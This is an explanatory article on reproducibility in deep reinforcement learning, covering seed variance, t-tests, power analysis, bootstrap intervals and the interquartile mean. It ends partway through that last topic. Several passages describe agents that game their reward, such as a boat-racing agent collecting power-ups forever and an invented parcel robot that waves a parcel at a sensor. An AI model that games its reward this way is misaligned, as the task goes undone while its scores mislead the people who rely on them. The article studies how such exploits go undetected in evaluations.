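# Why deep reinforcement learning reproducibility studies measured returns rather than strategies

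## Runs, returns and strategies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network to choose its actions. This approach has produced programs that outplay people at Atari video games, Go and poker. But a researcher who trains the same algorithm twice on the same task, with the same settings, can get one agent that does well and one that does badly. Between 2017 and 2021, a series of papers measured this variation and proposed rules for dealing with it. Nearly all measured it in points scored, and few recorded what the agents had learned to do to score them.

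### From an episode to a number

François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe training as an exchange between an agent and an environment. At each time step, the agent observes the environment (for example, the joint angles of a simulated robot or the pixels of a game screen) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which is a single number. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the policy receives more reward.

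An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until the game ends, the robot falls over or time runs out. The return is the total reward from that attempt. During training the agent usually maximises the expected value of a discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Published scores are usually undiscounted totals.

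A run is one complete training of an agent from scratch. During a run, researchers test the policy at intervals and plot its average return against the number of training steps to get a learning curve. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial on comparing algorithms, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) averaged 10 test episodes for each point on the curve and took the mean of the last 10 points as the run's performance, reducing 100 episodes of behaviour to one number. They treated this number as a random variable sampled once per run. Most of the statistical advice in this literature is about the number's distribution across runs, called the return distribution.

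Most of the evidence comes from two families of tasks. The first uses the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the agent sets the torque at the joints of a simulated body and earns reward mainly for moving forward. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that can move only within a vertical plane. Hopper has a single leg and gets a bonus for every step it survives, Swimmer is a jointed chain in a water-like medium, and Humanoid is a full body with 22 degrees of freedom. The second family is several dozen Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s, where the reward comes from the game score.

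### Why identical settings give different runs

Computers generate random numbers from a formula, and the seed is the number that starts the formula. In a typical run, the random numbers determine the network's initial weights, the agent's exploratory actions (early in training it acts largely at random to learn which actions earn reward), the choice of past experience for each update, and chance events in the environment. A new seed usually changes all of these together.

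Such differences matter more in reinforcement learning than in image classification, because the agent produces its own data instead of learning from a fixed set. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, one agent may move left in the first seconds and hit the ball while a nearly identical agent moves right and misses. The two then train on different experience, so their policies diverge, which makes their later experience differ even more. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) call this a "cascading effect" in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. To measure it, they wrote a version of deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm for Atari games, in which they controlled every source of randomness, and then let one source vary at a time. Each group had five networks, which trained on Breakout for 20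 million steps and then played 100 test episodes.

| Source left free to vary | Mean final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Graphics processor arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.41% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.65% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.85% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.61% |
| Choice of past experience | 132.84 | 8.89 | 6.69% |

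Five networks per group is too few to rank the sources with much confidence. Nagarajan and colleagues could not separate the effect of initial weights from that of exploration. The environment group also played a harder version of the game, in which the previous action repeats with probability 0.25, so its low mean is unsurprising.

The graphics processor row is unusual because every seed stayed fixed. Graphics processors carry out many operations in parallel, in an order that can change between runs, and rounding makes the last digits of a sum depend on that order. These tiny differences took tens of thousands of steps to change an action, but by the end of training they had produced a spread of about 12%. Even the fully controlled program gave a different learning curve on a second machine with different hardware and software.

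Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They compared two sets of 100 runs of one Atari algorithm, using the same seeds in both sets, and found only a small correlation between the scores. A seed therefore does not fully determine a run. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that physical robots add further sources of variation, such as sensor delays. It also criticizes many researchers for neither controlling these sources nor describing any controls.

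### Many strategies, one return

Runs can differ in their returns, and they can also differ in strategy, meaning what the trained agent does, put into words: it runs on its feet, or it slides along on its back. The return is a poor guide to the strategy, and a piece of notation from Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, helps to show why. Let d(s,a) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, and let r(s,a) be the reward for doing so. The average reward per step is then

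Σ r(s,a) · d(s,a),

summed over all states and actions. The list of values d(s,a) is a profile of the agent's whole behaviour, and in any interesting task it has an enormous number of entries. The score is one weighted sum of them. If two activities pay equally well, a policy can shift time from one to the other and leave the sum unchanged, so no calculation leads back from the sum to the profile.

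This happens in practice as well as in algebra. Zahavy and colleagues trained sets of policies in which each policy had to earn at least a fixed fraction of the best known return while behaving as differently as possible from the others. On a task that rewards a simulated walker for standing, the policies stood on both legs, on either leg, with the legs spread, or while stamping, all with high reward. An earlier paper, *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021), reports a simulated dog that learned several ways of standing on three legs, again with high reward. In a control without the diversity requirement, the dog stood on four legs every time, so ordinary training can keep finding the same strategy even when a task allows many.

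Sometimes, though, changing the seed is enough to produce a different strategy. In a series of blog posts, Recht (2018) showed four Humanoid gaits that all pass the benchmark's success threshold of 6,000 points. None of them looks much like human walking. On almost a quarter of seeds, training was slow and settled on "rather peculiar gaits". The method was random search over linear policies, with no deep network, but the body and the reward were the ones that deep reinforcement learning papers used.

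Some of these oddities are harmless, but two sorts of unwanted strategy need separate names. An exploit earns high reward through a flaw in the task or its scoring, without doing what the designers intended. Researchers who work on language models call this reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a boat-racing game whose designers wanted the agent to finish the race. The game also gave points for collecting power-ups, and an agent could score more by collecting them indefinitely than by finishing.

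A local optimum is a strategy that small changes cannot improve although a better one exists. Irpan's example is a HalfCheetah that learned to move forward while lying on its back. Irpan guesses that falling forward beat standing still, that a burst of force after the fall then turned it into a backflip that earned slightly more reward, and that from there it was easier to learn to shuffle along upside down than to get up and run. Running properly would have earned more, so the reward function was not at fault. Bad luck can be enough to lead an agent into a local optimum, and *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) mentions poor initial weights and poor random actions early in training as causes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports that on Swimmer an agent can curl up and flail without swimming and still collect a return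 of about 130.

In 2018, Irpan described reward hacking as the exception and poor local optima as "much more common", though this was a practitioner's impression and not based on a count. The distinction matters when interpreting returns, because a successful exploit usually raises the score above that of intended play, while a poor local optimum leaves it below what intended play could reach. The categories can overlap, since an exploit that scores lower than intended play is also a local optimum if training cannot escape it.

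### A made-up task

In an invented example, a simulated robot has to carry parcels from a shelf to a chute, and a sensor at the mouth of the chute adds one point whenever a parcel passes it. An agent that does the job as intended scores about 100 per episode. But the sensor also adds points when the robot holds a parcel in its gripper and waves it back and forth. An agent that finds this exploit delivers nothing and scores about 200. Each run has a one-in-ten chance of finding the exploit, and the final returns of runs that learn the same strategy have a standard deviation of 10.

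Here are 20 illustrative runs that differ only in their seeds.

| Run | Return | Strategy | Run | Return | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | delivers | 11 | 107 | delivers |
| 2 | 93 | delivers | 12 | 99 | delivers |
| 3 | 111 | delivers | 13 | 81 | delivers |
| 4 | 98 | delivers | 14 | 105 | delivers |
| 5 | 86 | delivers | 15 | 114 | delivers |
| 6 | 101 | delivers | 16 | 193 | **exploit** |
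| 7 | 207 | **exploit** | 17 | 96 | delivers |
| 8 | 95 | delivers | 18 | 109 | delivers |
| 9 | 119 | delivers | 19 | 89 | delivers |
| 10 | 91 | delivers | 20 | 102 | delivers |

The 18 runs without the exploit average a return of 100, the two with it average 200, and all 20 together average 110 with a standard deviation of about 32. A reader who saw only the mean would think the robot delivers parcels slightly better than it does. The individual returns would show that runs 7 and 16 had much higher returns than the rest, but the reader would still have to watch those runs to learn whether the robot had found a trick or a faster route to the chute.

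The gap between the groups comes from the point values chosen for the example. If waving a parcel earned about 100 points instead of 200, the strategy column would stay the same, but the returns would form a single cluster in which the two exploits would not stand out.

### The papers of 2017 to 2021

The literature grew quickly, and each paper took up a somewhat different part of the problem:

- **2017.** Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, showed that seeds alone could make one algorithm look like two, and Henderson and colleagues extended the inquiry to more algorithms and tasks, and to differences between codebases.
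- **2018.** Mania, Guy and Recht evaluated a random-search method over hundreds of seeds, Colas and colleagues worked out how many seeds a comparison needs, and Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the sources of randomness.
- **2019.** Clary and colleagues argued for publishing the whole distribution of a trained agent's scores, and *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* took the question to physical robots.
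- **2020.** Chan and colleagues proposed measures of how reliable an algorithm is during and after training, and Jordan and colleagues a way of ranking algorithms that need no tuning.
- **2021.** Agarwal and colleagues recommended intervals and more robust averages for researchers who can afford only a handful of runs.

The habits of this period have lasted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on 17 Atari games with three seeds and ten episodes per seed. It measures performance by raw returns, the change in performance when the game changes, and the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores).

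All of these papers start by observing that training the same algorithm again can produce a different agent. Why did they describe the difference almost entirely in terms of return? When can returns alone reveal that some runs found an exploit?

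## How many runs are needed to compare two algorithms

Suppose a research group trains a new algorithm five times and gets a higher average return than from five runs of an older one. The new algorithm may be better, or it may have had luckier seeds. Between 2017 and 2019, several papers applied standard statistical tools for telling these apart to deep reinforcement learning. They calculated how many runs a researcher needs to show that one algorithm's average return is higher than another's. They did not calculate how many runs it takes to notice that an algorithm sometimes learns a strange strategy, which requires a separate calculation.

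### Ten identical runs, split in two

Islam and colleagues knew of public codebases that search for the best random seed. They wanted to know whether a researcher could make an established algorithm look significantly worse, or a new one significantly better, just by choosing seeds. They trained trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, ten times on HalfCheetah with their best settings, changing only the seed. Then they randomly divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group.

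The two average curves diverged, and a t-test on them gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both groups came from the same distribution. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05, so this one would count as significant even though both groups did come from the same distribution. The same experiment on Hopper gave no significant difference (p = 0.18). Henderson and colleagues, whose team included members of the first one, reprinted the HalfCheetah result in their larger study.

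The p-value is hard to interpret because it is unclear which measurements the t-test compared. A t-test compares two sets of independent measurements, which here would most obviously be the five final returns from each group. With samples of that size, however, a t of 9.09 always gives a p-value below 0.001, and about 0.00002 if the two groups vary equally, which is lower than the published value. According to a footnote, the published figures are an average of t-tests "across entire training distributions". In another footnote in the same paper, a comparison of two TRPO settings on Hopper has t = −0.13 and p = 0.23. A single two-sided test could not give both values, because a t that close to zero implies a p-value near 0.9. The t values and p-values therefore seem to be separate averages over many tests, probably at successive points in training.

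Testing many points on a curve gives little more evidence than testing one, because the same five runs supply every point, and a group that is ahead at one point will usually be ahead at the next. In the supplement to their larger study, Henderson and colleagues compared different algorithms in the more usual way, with one average return per run and five runs per algorithm. In that comparison, a t of 4.59 corresponds to p = 0.002, as expected for samples of that size.

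Some splits can also look significant by chance. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of them would be significant in a test with a 5% error rate. The p-value therefore doesn't measure how strong a warning the experiment gives. It is still a good warning, since anyone who had seen only the two average curves would have believed they came from different algorithms.

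In the parcel robot example from the first section, runs 1 to 5 have an average return of 98.4, and runs 6 to 10 have an average of 122.6. If someone published these as results from two algorithms, the second would seem 24 points better. Nearly all of that difference comes from run 7, in which the robot waves a parcel in front of the sensor.

### Welch's t-test

Colas and colleagues recommended a version of the t-test that does not assume that both algorithms vary equally from run to run. For Welch's t-test, let x̄₁ and x̄₂ be the average returns of the two algorithms, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of their returns across runs, and N₁ and N₂ the numbers of runs. The test statistic is

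t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂).

The numerator is the observed difference and the denominator is the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. The researcher compares t with a bell-shaped curve, the t-distribution, whose tails are heavier when there are few runs. A quantity called the degrees of freedom sets the weight of the tails:

ν ≈ (s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)² / [ s₁⁴/(N₁²(N₁ − 1)) + s₂⁴/(N₂²(N₂ − 1)) ].

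The standard deviations of the two groups of parcel runs are 9.7 and 48.4. The formulas give t = −1.10 with about 4.3 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.33, so the test correctly finds no significant difference. The exploit in run 7 raised the second group's average, but it also multiplied that group's standard deviation by five. This made the average less reliable, because the calculation treats the exploit as random variation between runs.

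Such a test can go wrong in two ways. A type I error, or false positive, is a significant result when the algorithms do not differ. The researcher sets its intended rate, α, usually at 0.05. A type II error is a failure to detect a real difference. Its probability is β, and the statistical power of the test is 1 − β.

Colas and colleagues demonstrated a false positive by comparing two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah, labelled "Algo1" and "Algo2", that came from the same code. The code was a standard implementation of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a common choice for tasks with continuous actions such as joint torques. The confidence intervals of the average learning curves barely overlapped, and Welch's test found a significant difference (p = 0.031). So did a bootstrap test, which draws new samples from the observed runs thousands of times, with repeats allowed, to see how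 the difference in averages varies. It put the higher-scoring set's advantage between 259 and 1,564 points.

### Choosing the number of runs in advance

A false positive can lead researchers to publish an algorithm that is no better than the one it was compared with. A type II error, which is a failure to detect a real difference, can lead them to discard a good algorithm, and it is much more likely when they use few runs. Researchers can use power analysis to calculate how many runs will keep the probability of a type II error, β, acceptably low, commonly at 0.2 or less.

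As a demonstration, Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG, one that explores by adding random noise to the agent's actions and one that explores by adding it to the network's weights. In a pilot study with five seeds each on HalfCheetah, the average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference of 1,382 points was large but not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1).

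If the true difference is ε, the test statistic will on average be near t_ε = ε / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N). The result counts as significant only if t exceeds a threshold t_α. The chance of a miss is therefore approximately

β = F(t_α − t_ε),

where F is the cumulative t-distribution, which gives the probability of a value below its argument. With five seeds per variant and a true difference of 1,382, t_ε is about 1.85 and the threshold is about 1.88. The expected result falls just short of significance, so the test misses the difference a little more than half the time (51%). With ten seeds, t_ε rises to 2.62 while the threshold drops to 1.74, and the chance of a miss falls to 19%.

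These figures assume a one-tailed test, which can detect an advantage only in a direction chosen beforehand. A researcher who does not know which variant should perform better needs a two-tailed test, which has a higher threshold. The same calculation then gives a miss rate of about 68% with five seeds and 31% with ten.

When Colas and colleagues ran ten seeds of each variant, both of their tests detected the difference. They warned, however, that a power analysis depends on accurate estimates of the standard deviations, and that five runs tend to underestimate them. In one simulated case, 17 runs per algorithm were needed, but with ordinary bad luck a pilot of five runs could have led to an estimate of seven. They advised using at least 20 runs in the pilot, and then doing more runs than the power analysis indicates.

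### Returns that do not follow a bell curve

The t-test also assumes that returns are roughly normally distributed. Colas and colleagues checked how much this matters using 42 runs of the action-noise variant of DDPG. They repeatedly drew two groups of returns from these runs and tested whether the groups differed. Since all the runs came from one algorithm, every significant result was a false positive. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave false positives about 10% of the time, twice its intended rate, and Welch's test did so slightly more than 5% of the time.

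They attributed the bootstrap's errors to small samples. For Welch's test, they suggested that the returns were not normal, and added in parentheses that the histogram "seems to reveal a bimodal distribution", meaning one with two peaks. The tutorial treats the second peak as a possible violation of a test's assumptions and recommends a stricter significance level, but does not describe what the agents in either peak were doing. HalfCheetah is the task in which one agent learned to travel on its back, so a local optimum is a reasonable guess for the lower peak, but the 42 returns alone cannot confirm it.

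A year later, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, systematically studied the effect of the return distribution's shape. They simulated returns from normal, log-normal (with a long tail on one side) and bimodal (with two equal normal peaks) distributions, all with the same mean and standard deviation. They applied six statistical tests to thousands of simulated comparisons and counted how often each test found a difference that did not exist or missed a real one.

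They measured differences by the relative effect size, which is the difference between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. An effect size of 1 means the better algorithm's average is one standard deviation higher. The table gives the power of Welch's test when the two algorithms' distributions have the same shape and spread.

| Relative effect size | Runs per algorithm | Normal | Bimodal | Log-normal |
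|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 18.6% | 16.8% | 24.7% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 69.3% | 68.5% | 71.9% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 94.0% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| 1 | 5 | 26.9% | 23.2% | 39.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 55.3% | 53.9% | 64.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 86.2% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| 2 | 5 | 77.1% | 77.6% | 81.2% |
| 2 | 10 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 95.9% |

Based on results like these, Colas and colleagues recommended about 100 runs per algorithm for an effect size of 0.5, about 20 for an effect size of 1, and 5 to 10 for an effect size of 2. The figure of 100 is higher than necessary because they tried 50 and 100 runs but nothing in between. A standard formula gives about 63.

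The normal and bimodal columns are almost the same, so Welch's test works about as well when the returns have two peaks as when they have one. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know which algorithm has the higher average. It also means that a researcher can follow all of the guide's recommendations without finding out that the returns had two peaks.

The false positive rates depended more on the shape of the distributions. Welch's test was the most robust of the six, but when one distribution was skewed it could give false positives in about 10% of comparisons, and more runs did not help. Rank tests did worse because they assume that both distributions have the same shape, though textbooks often recommend them for data that are not normal. When one distribution is skewed and the other is symmetric, each additional run in the long tail ranks above everything in the other group, so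 the bias grows with the number of runs. The bootstrap test needed about 50 runs per algorithm to be reliable.

An even split between two peaks is also a fairly easy case. In the parcel task, nine runs fall in the lower peak for every one in the upper peak. This makes the return distribution strongly skewed, so the log-normal simulations are the better guide to it.

Colas and colleagues also trained two real algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed DDPG (TD3), 192 times each on HalfCheetah. SAC had the higher average return, with a relative effect size of 0.93. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take 10 to 15 runs of each algorithm. This was one of the largest collections of repeated deep reinforcement learning runs of its time, comparable to the 100-seed evaluation of random search from the year before, and the guide used it as two lists of 192 returns.

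### A test that is sensitive to shape

One test in circulation did respond to more than the average. Henderson and colleagues had proposed three ways to compare algorithms: the t-test, the bootstrap, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For the last of these, let F₁(x) be the fraction of the first algorithm's runs with returns of x or less, and F₂(x) the same fraction for the second algorithm. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two at any x:

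D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

Any difference between the distributions can widen this gap, whether in average, spread or number of peaks. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can therefore disagree with the t-test, as it does in the supplement to Henderson and colleagues when TRPO is compared with another algorithm, PPO. On HalfCheetah, only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found a significant difference (p = 0.036, against p = 0.067 for the t-test). On Hopper, only the t-test did (p = 0.033, against p = 0.209 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test).

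Colas and colleagues rejected the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in both of their papers. In a 2018 footnote, they objected that it cannot show which of two algorithms is better. In 2019 they explained that it tests whether two distributions are equal, not whether their centres differ. The objection is sound for their purpose, because an algorithm with the same average as another but twice the spread would produce a significant result without showing the researcher which one to use.

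The parcel task suggests that dropping the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not deprive the field of its only way to detect exploits, because the t-test can detect one with fewer runs. Suppose one algorithm finds the exploit in a tenth of its runs, and a second algorithm is identical except that it never does. The largest gap between their cumulative distributions, D, is then about 0.1. At the 5% level, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold for significance is roughly 1.36 × √(2/n) with n runs per algorithm, and it does not fall to 0.1 until n is about 370. The exploit also raises the first algorithm's average by 10 points, which a t-test can detect with 80% power using about 86 runs per algorithm.

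With the sample sizes of 2017, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was very coarse. Comparing five runs with five can only give a D of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and only the last two are significant. The test is useful when a large share of one algorithm's runs behave differently from the other's, but it is poor at detecting a rare strategy. Even a significant result would show only that the returns differ in some way, and the researcher would still have to find out why.

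### The chance of seeing a rare strategy

All these calculations concern the difference between two algorithms. Someone worried about exploits may have only one algorithm, and wants to know whether any of its runs will produce an exploit.

Let p be the probability that a run learns the strategy in question. (This p has nothing to do with the p-value.) The probability that one run does not learn it is 1 − p. Runs with different seeds are independent, so the probability that none of n runs learns it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of seeing the strategy at least once is therefore

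1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the parcel task, each run has a probability p = 0.1 of finding the exploit. The chance that every run misses it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, with five runs and 35% with ten. A researcher needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once, because 29 is the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is at most 0.05.

| Share of runs that learn the strategy | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | Chance in 10 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
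|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 25% | 76% | 94% | 11 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 299 |

Five runs, the customary number in 2017, were enough to reveal a behavior that appears in half of an algorithm's training runs, but one that appears in only a tenth would more likely than not be absent from all five.

The same expression also works in reverse. If a researcher makes n runs and none of them shows an exploit, the exploit may still exist, but it can't be very common. The highest frequency that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives an upper bound of

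1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an exploit appears in none of five runs, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is about 45%. The bound falls to 26% after ten runs without the exploit and 3% after 100. For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation, where n is the number of runs. A paper that reports five runs without an exploit therefore has not ruled out, at that confidence level, one that occurs in 40% of runs. The 42 DDPG runs could have limited the frequency of any strategy absent from them to about 7%, and the 192 SAC runs to about 1.5%, but only if somebody had sorted the agents by what they did.

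The formula assumes that the observer recognises the strategy whenever it occurs. If a reviewer spots the parcel-waving in only half of the runs that have it, the effective frequency falls from 10% to 5%, and the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once rises from 29 to 59. Measuring how common a strategy is takes more runs than seeing it once. Two exploits in 20 runs, as in the table of the first section, are compatible with a true frequency from about 1% to 32%.

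*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used 250 runs to estimate each of its return distributions. At one learning rate, deep Q-learning had a long tail of bad runs on Lunar Lander, a task about landing a small spacecraft. An experiment with three seeds would probably miss that tail and average only successful runs, making the algorithm look stable when it isn't.

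Exploits tend to have high returns, so another habit of the period, reporting only the best runs, made them more likely to appear in published results. In the literature survey by Henderson and colleagues, one paper reported only its top five runs and another only its top two or three. If a group trains the parcel robot ten times and reports the best two runs, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them is an exploit and a 26% chance that both are. The group would describe any exploit it reported this way as the algorithm at its best.

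### Seed counts in recent work

Later guidance has mostly recommended more runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says five runs are almost always too few to support strong claims, and warns that even 30 can be too few if the distribution is heavily skewed. It also suggests plotting individual runs. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, found that bootstrap confidence intervals for comparisons across many tasks were unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and task. It estimated that running enough seeds would take at least 20 to 50 times more compute.

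The calculation from 2018 is now in use for language models too, many of which go through reinforcement learning after their initial training. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives it in a simplified form. To detect a difference Δ between two training methods with standard deviation σ across seeds, the number of seeds for each method (each "arm" of the comparison) is

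n ≈ 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² / Δ².

The constants z_α = 1.96 and z_β = 0.84 correspond to a two-tailed test at the 5% level with 80% power. In Verma's own experiments, σ was about 5 percentage points of accuracy. The formula gives 16 seeds per arm for a gain of 5 points, 44 for a gain of 3 points and about 99 for a gain of 2 points. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed. Verma observes that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds, and concludes that most published gains of 2 points lack sufficient evidence, including most of the book's own before this calculation.

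The σ in the formula should be the standard deviation across training runs. A model's score also varies between checkpoints of one run and between sets of test questions, but neither shows how much a new training run would differ. Reducing σ also reduces the number of runs needed. Verma reports that one configuration, which stored the model's weights at lower precision, had about a third of the usual standard deviation across seeds. This cut the number of seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7.

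*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models that learn to reason in Greek, reports similar figures. When a 35-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned, its scores had a standard deviation of about 4.4 points across seeds. Confirming the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per arm, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Scores varied more between seeds than between any of the training recipes, but two behaviours changed little across three seeds. The model's written reasoning was always in Greek, and its length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Three seeds are too few to rule out less common behaviours, however, since one that appears in a fifth of runs would be absent from all three about half the time.

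Researchers who do record behaviour often record it as a yes or no, which requires more runs. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of agent with 30 seeds each to find and pick up a ball in a small grid world. Detecting a 10-point difference in the final success rate took 11 seeds per agent. Many papers instead count an agent as having acquired the task if its success rate passes some threshold. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that passed took 93 seeds. Much of this increase came from noise in the evaluation. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed saved agents with new random numbers, the pass or fail result changed for 8 of 30 runs of one kind of agent. Testing each agent three more times and using those results cut the requirement from 93 seeds to 46.

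A label such as "exploit" could have the same noise if it is based on one or two episodes. Even with perfect labels, it takes about 200 runs of each algorithm to distinguish one that finds an exploit in 10% of runs from one that finds it in 20%.

But recording strategies can also reduce the number of runs an ordinary comparison needs. Suppose an improved algorithm for the parcel robot delivers 10 more parcels per episode and finds the sensor exploit as often as before, with the exploit's return also 10 points higher. Returns within each strategy have a standard deviation of 10, so without the exploit Verma's formula would give 16 runs of each algorithm. The exploit raises the overall standard deviation to about 32, which raises the requirement to 157 runs. A researcher who has labelled the runs by strategy can set the exploits aside and compare only the runs that deliver parcels, which takes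 about 18 runs of each algorithm. A researcher who has only the returns needs almost nine times as many, mostly to average out a difference between strategies that watching the robot would have explained.

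## Intervals and aggregate scores, and what they discard

The tests in the previous section compare two algorithms on one task, but benchmark papers usually compare several on dozens of tasks and give each algorithm one summary score. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a way to compute these summaries from three to ten runs per task, since few groups have the computing power for more (five runs on each of 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time). They advised against significance tests, whose yes-or-no results readers often misinterpret, and recommended intervals, an average that leaves out extreme scores (the interquartile mean), and a plot of the whole set of scores. These tools are still in use. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms using the interquartile mean and another of the 2021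 measures, the optimality gap.

### Putting tasks on one scale

The method starts from a table with a row for each of M tasks and a column for each of N runs. One game may pay in single points and another in thousands, so an average of raw returns would mostly reflect the games with the largest numbers. Researchers therefore convert each return R into a normalised score:

x = (R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random).

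R_random is the return of an agent that acts at random, and R_reference is the return of a standard player. For Atari, this is usually an average human, so a score of 0 means random play and a score of 1 means human-level play. Omi and colleagues, whose agents learn from recorded data, use the policy that produced the data as the reference.

Suppose that in the parcel task, random actions score 0 and a competent human operator scores 100. Runs that deliver parcels then have normalised scores near 1, while runs that wave a parcel in front of the sensor have scores near 2, about twice the operator's score.

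An agent can get a huge normalised score without any exploit if the human reference player was weak. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, point out that the human whose scores are usually used to normalise Atari results played poorly on a few games, including Crazy Climber, James Bond and Video Pinball. Two of the agents that Agarwal and colleagues examined had normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. In a benchmark of 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as human-level play on all the others combined.

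### The Atari 100k case study

To avoid this problem, papers on the Atari 100k benchmark usually reported a median. The benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Researchers averaged the runs for each game and took the median of the 26 averages. Agarwal and colleagues tested how much this median depends on luck. They trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, drew random sets of 3 to 100 runs, and recomputed the median for each set.

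With few runs, the medians varied widely. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although the published medians ranked OTR higher. The medians were also biased, because the median of noisy averages is generally not centred on the median that unlimited runs would give. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median shifted by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, while its average improvement over a competitor was only 0.08.

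In the case study, dependable medians required 50 to 100 runs per game, more than the 20 or 30 commonly assumed in the field to be enough. Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement.

Part of the disagreement between published results came from how papers scored their algorithms, not from seeds. The paper that introduced the algorithm CURL reported the best of ten evaluations made during training, while other papers reported performance at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored another algorithm, DER, in the same generous way, its score was far above CURL's published result.

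### Intervals from resampling

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of many repetitions of the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues compute it with a stratified version of the bootstrap from the previous section. They resample the N runs of each of the M tasks separately, so every task keeps its weight, and compute the aggregate score (the mean, for example) from all M × N drawn scores. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the aggregate scores across resamples. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses 56 games with three runs each, so each of its 50,000 resamples contains 168 scores.

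Pooling the tasks makes the interval usable with few runs. Agarwal and colleagues checked their intervals against 200 runs of DER. The intervals had good coverage with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. An interval for the mean score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs. Because bootstrap intervals are often too narrow, *Position* uses them only to estimate the minimum number of runs a comparison needs.

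Resampling can only reuse existing runs. If a group trains the parcel robot three times, there is a 73% chance that none of the runs will contain the exploit, in which case no resample will either.

For the 20 runs in the first section, the bootstrap interval for the mean is roughly 0.98 to 1.25. Most of that width comes from how often a resample includes run 7 or run 16, the two exploits. A reader can tell from the interval that the mean is uncertain, but not that the robot has two ways of earning points.

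### Dropping the highest and lowest quarters

To compute the interquartile mean (IQM), sort all K = M × N scores from lowest to highest, x₍₁₎ to x₍K₎, drop a quarter from each end and average the rest. When K is divisible by 4,

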